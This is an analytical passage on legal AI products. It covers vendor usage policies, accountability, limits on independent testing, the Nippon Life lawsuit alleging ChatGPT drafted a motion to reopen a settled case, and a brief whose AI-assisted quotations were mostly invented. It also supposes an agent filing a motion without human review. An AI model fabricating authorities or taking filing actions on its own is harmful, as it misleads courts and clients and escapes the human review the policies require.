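Thomson Reuters' *AI Usage Policy* (2026) forbids customers from using the company's AI to help give legal advice unless a licensed or qualified professional reviews the output first. A lawyer who forwards a CoCounsel memo to a client without reading it may therefore breach their contract with Thomson Reuters as well as their professional duties.

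An earlier version of OpenAI's usage policies, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, barred the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a licensed professional's involvement. The current *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, instead apply this restriction to people who build or offer AI tools that give others such advice. A lawyer researching a brief should be safe under either version, but a firm that puts an advice chatbot on its website needs a lawyer involved.

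The same policy requires human review before AI automates high-stakes legal actions, including submissions. An agent that drafted and filed a motion on its own would break this rule.

OpenAI's terms for personal accounts forbid using output about a person for any purpose that could have a legal or material effect on that person. Read literally, this rule could stop a lawyer from using a personal account to draft a complaint against a named defendant. The examples in the terms are decisions about people, such as whether to employ or insure them, so OpenAI may not have meant to cover litigation.

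Anthropic requires safeguards such as human oversight and disclosure of AI use when Claude is used for legal matters, but its *Usage policy update* says these apply to output shown to consumers, not to dealings between businesses. The safeguards would therefore matter more for a public legal-help chatbot than for a firm's internal research.

A model developer's rules can also apply inside a legal product. Thomson Reuters' *Product Specific Terms for Legal Products and Services with AI Functionality* (2026) require customers to follow the policies of any outside AI provider whose model powers a feature they use. If Thomson Reuters changes the model behind CoCounsel, users may have to follow different rules.

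### What a legal vendor offers besides damages

A legal vendor takes practical responsibility for its collection. According to Ju, more than 1,200 full-time attorney-editors maintain the content of Westlaw and Practical Law. If a headnote misstates a case, they can correct it for every subscriber. Nobody at OpenAI maintains the law-firm articles that ChatGPT uses when it answers from the open web.

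This responsibility covers the sources better than the answers. An editor may have written the headnote that CoCounsel found, but no editor reviews the paragraph CoCounsel writes about it before the lawyer reads it. The size of Westlaw's editorial staff is therefore good evidence that its collection is reliable, but weaker evidence that an AI answer drawn from it is.

CoCounsel's citation ledger is another advantage. It could help a firm find out where an error began, which remained unclear in *Hill*, and show a court or insurer what the tool did. A firm can also keep prompts and answers from ChatGPT or Claude, but it has to make sure the record includes the sources the assistant used.

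Thomson Reuters may also provide help with technical problems by phone or online. A lawyer could report a bad answer and ask for a correction, though the company does not promise in its terms to make one.

The strongest pressure on a legal vendor is probably commercial, because its main customers are lawyers, who talk to each other and can decline to renew. Under the Thomson Reuters terms, subscriptions renew annually unless the customer gives 30 days' notice. A scandal over false citations could cost the company far more in lost subscriptions than it would pay under its liability cap. Commercial pressure works only if customers find out about the errors, which is difficult when most firms keep them private.

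### What outsiders can't inspect

A customer can open the cases that CoCounsel cites, but cannot see all of the instructions, search settings and models behind an answer. The law firm Steptoe points out that the vendor chooses the model. CoCounsel first ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and later moved to Anthropic's Claude. LexisNexis reserves the right to change its products' functions without notice.

General assistants have the same problem, since OpenAI and Anthropic also replace their models. But researchers can access many of those models through a developer interface and run the same questions repeatedly. That is harder with legal products, partly because of their terms of use.

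Neither the LexisNexis terms nor version 5.0 of the Thomson Reuters terms expressly forbids publishing test results. LexisNexis bans automated access without written permission, which an outside tester would need to run hundreds of questions by software. Its terms allow short quotations from its materials, so the tester could publish examples of errors. Thomson Reuters restricts automated downloading and allows trials only for the customer's own evaluation, so a law library that published a comparison based on a free trial could be in breach.

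The Thomson Reuters terms might deter a cautious firm from publishing its own count of CoCounsel's mistakes. They define the company's property to include "performance information" derived from a customer's use of its services, and customers may not publish that property without permission. Read broadly, this could cover the firm's count. The clause more naturally refers to technical data such as response times, and it does not override legal rights that a contract can't limit. But the liability cap does not protect a customer who breaks the restrictions on use.

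OpenAI's policy expressly permits model evaluation and benchmarking but bans "unsolicited safety testing", which it doesn't define. A test of whether ChatGPT cites real cases looks like benchmarking, but a test that tried to trick it into giving dangerous advice might not. The personal terms ban using software to extract output, so a researcher should use the developer interface for a large test.

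These rules partly explain why there is so little independent evidence on the largest legal products, but vendors could still publish their own data or invite outside testers. According to LLRX, critics want independent tests that use questions registered in advance and are repeated as the products change.

### Has a court made a provider pay?

The best-known lawsuit over a chatbot's legal advice was brought by a company affected by advice given to someone else. Nippon Life (2026) sued two OpenAI entities in federal court in Chicago on March 4, 2026. Pierga (2026) recounts in *GPT, Esquire* that Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim against the insurer in January 2024, on terms that barred her from bringing it again. She later raised concerns about the settlement with her lawyer and turned to ChatGPT.

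Nippon alleges that ChatGPT produced arguments that a woman's former lawyer had improperly pressured her into signing a blank signature page. She then filed a motion to reopen the case, which Nippon says ChatGPT drafted even though it had information about the settlement. A judge denied the motion on February 13, 2025. The woman had filed a new lawsuit against another insurer the day before, according to the National Law Review.

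Nippon wants the court to declare that OpenAI broke the Illinois law against practising law without a licence. It also seeks $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, as Canadian Lawyer's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI for practising law* reports.

In May 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss Nippon Life's lawsuit, arguing that responsibility lies with people who misuse ChatGPT to file bad motions. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) lists that request but no ruling on it. The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* reports that OpenAI also argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and use ChatGPT as a tool, and that users agree not to treat its output as a substitute for professional advice.

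That agreement supports OpenAI's argument that the decisions were Dela Torre's, but Nippon never accepted its terms. A liability cap in a user's contract should not limit claims by someone who is not a party to it. Nippon still has the problem of showing that ChatGPT caused its legal costs, even though a person chose to file the documents and a court could reject them.

Even if Nippon wins, its case might do little to help lawyers. Nippon claims that ChatGPT acted as an unlicensed lawyer for someone who had no lawyer. But a lawyer who uses ChatGPT or CoCounsel is licensed, and still decides what to tell the client and what to file.

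Regulators and legislators have concentrated on how companies present their tools. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had promoted its chatbot as a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer. The company had to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence. In early 2026 New York legislators were considering a bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

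A law firm that sued its research vendor would face obstacles that Nippon does not. It would have to overcome its contract with the vendor and explain why its own failure to read the case was not the real cause of the loss. It might also struggle to prove which tool made the mistake. According to Steptoe, the lawyer in *Noland v. Land of the Free* used ChatGPT to improve a brief and then checked it with Claude, Gemini and Grok. Twenty-one of the brief's 23 case quotations were invented, and the court sanctioned the lawyer.
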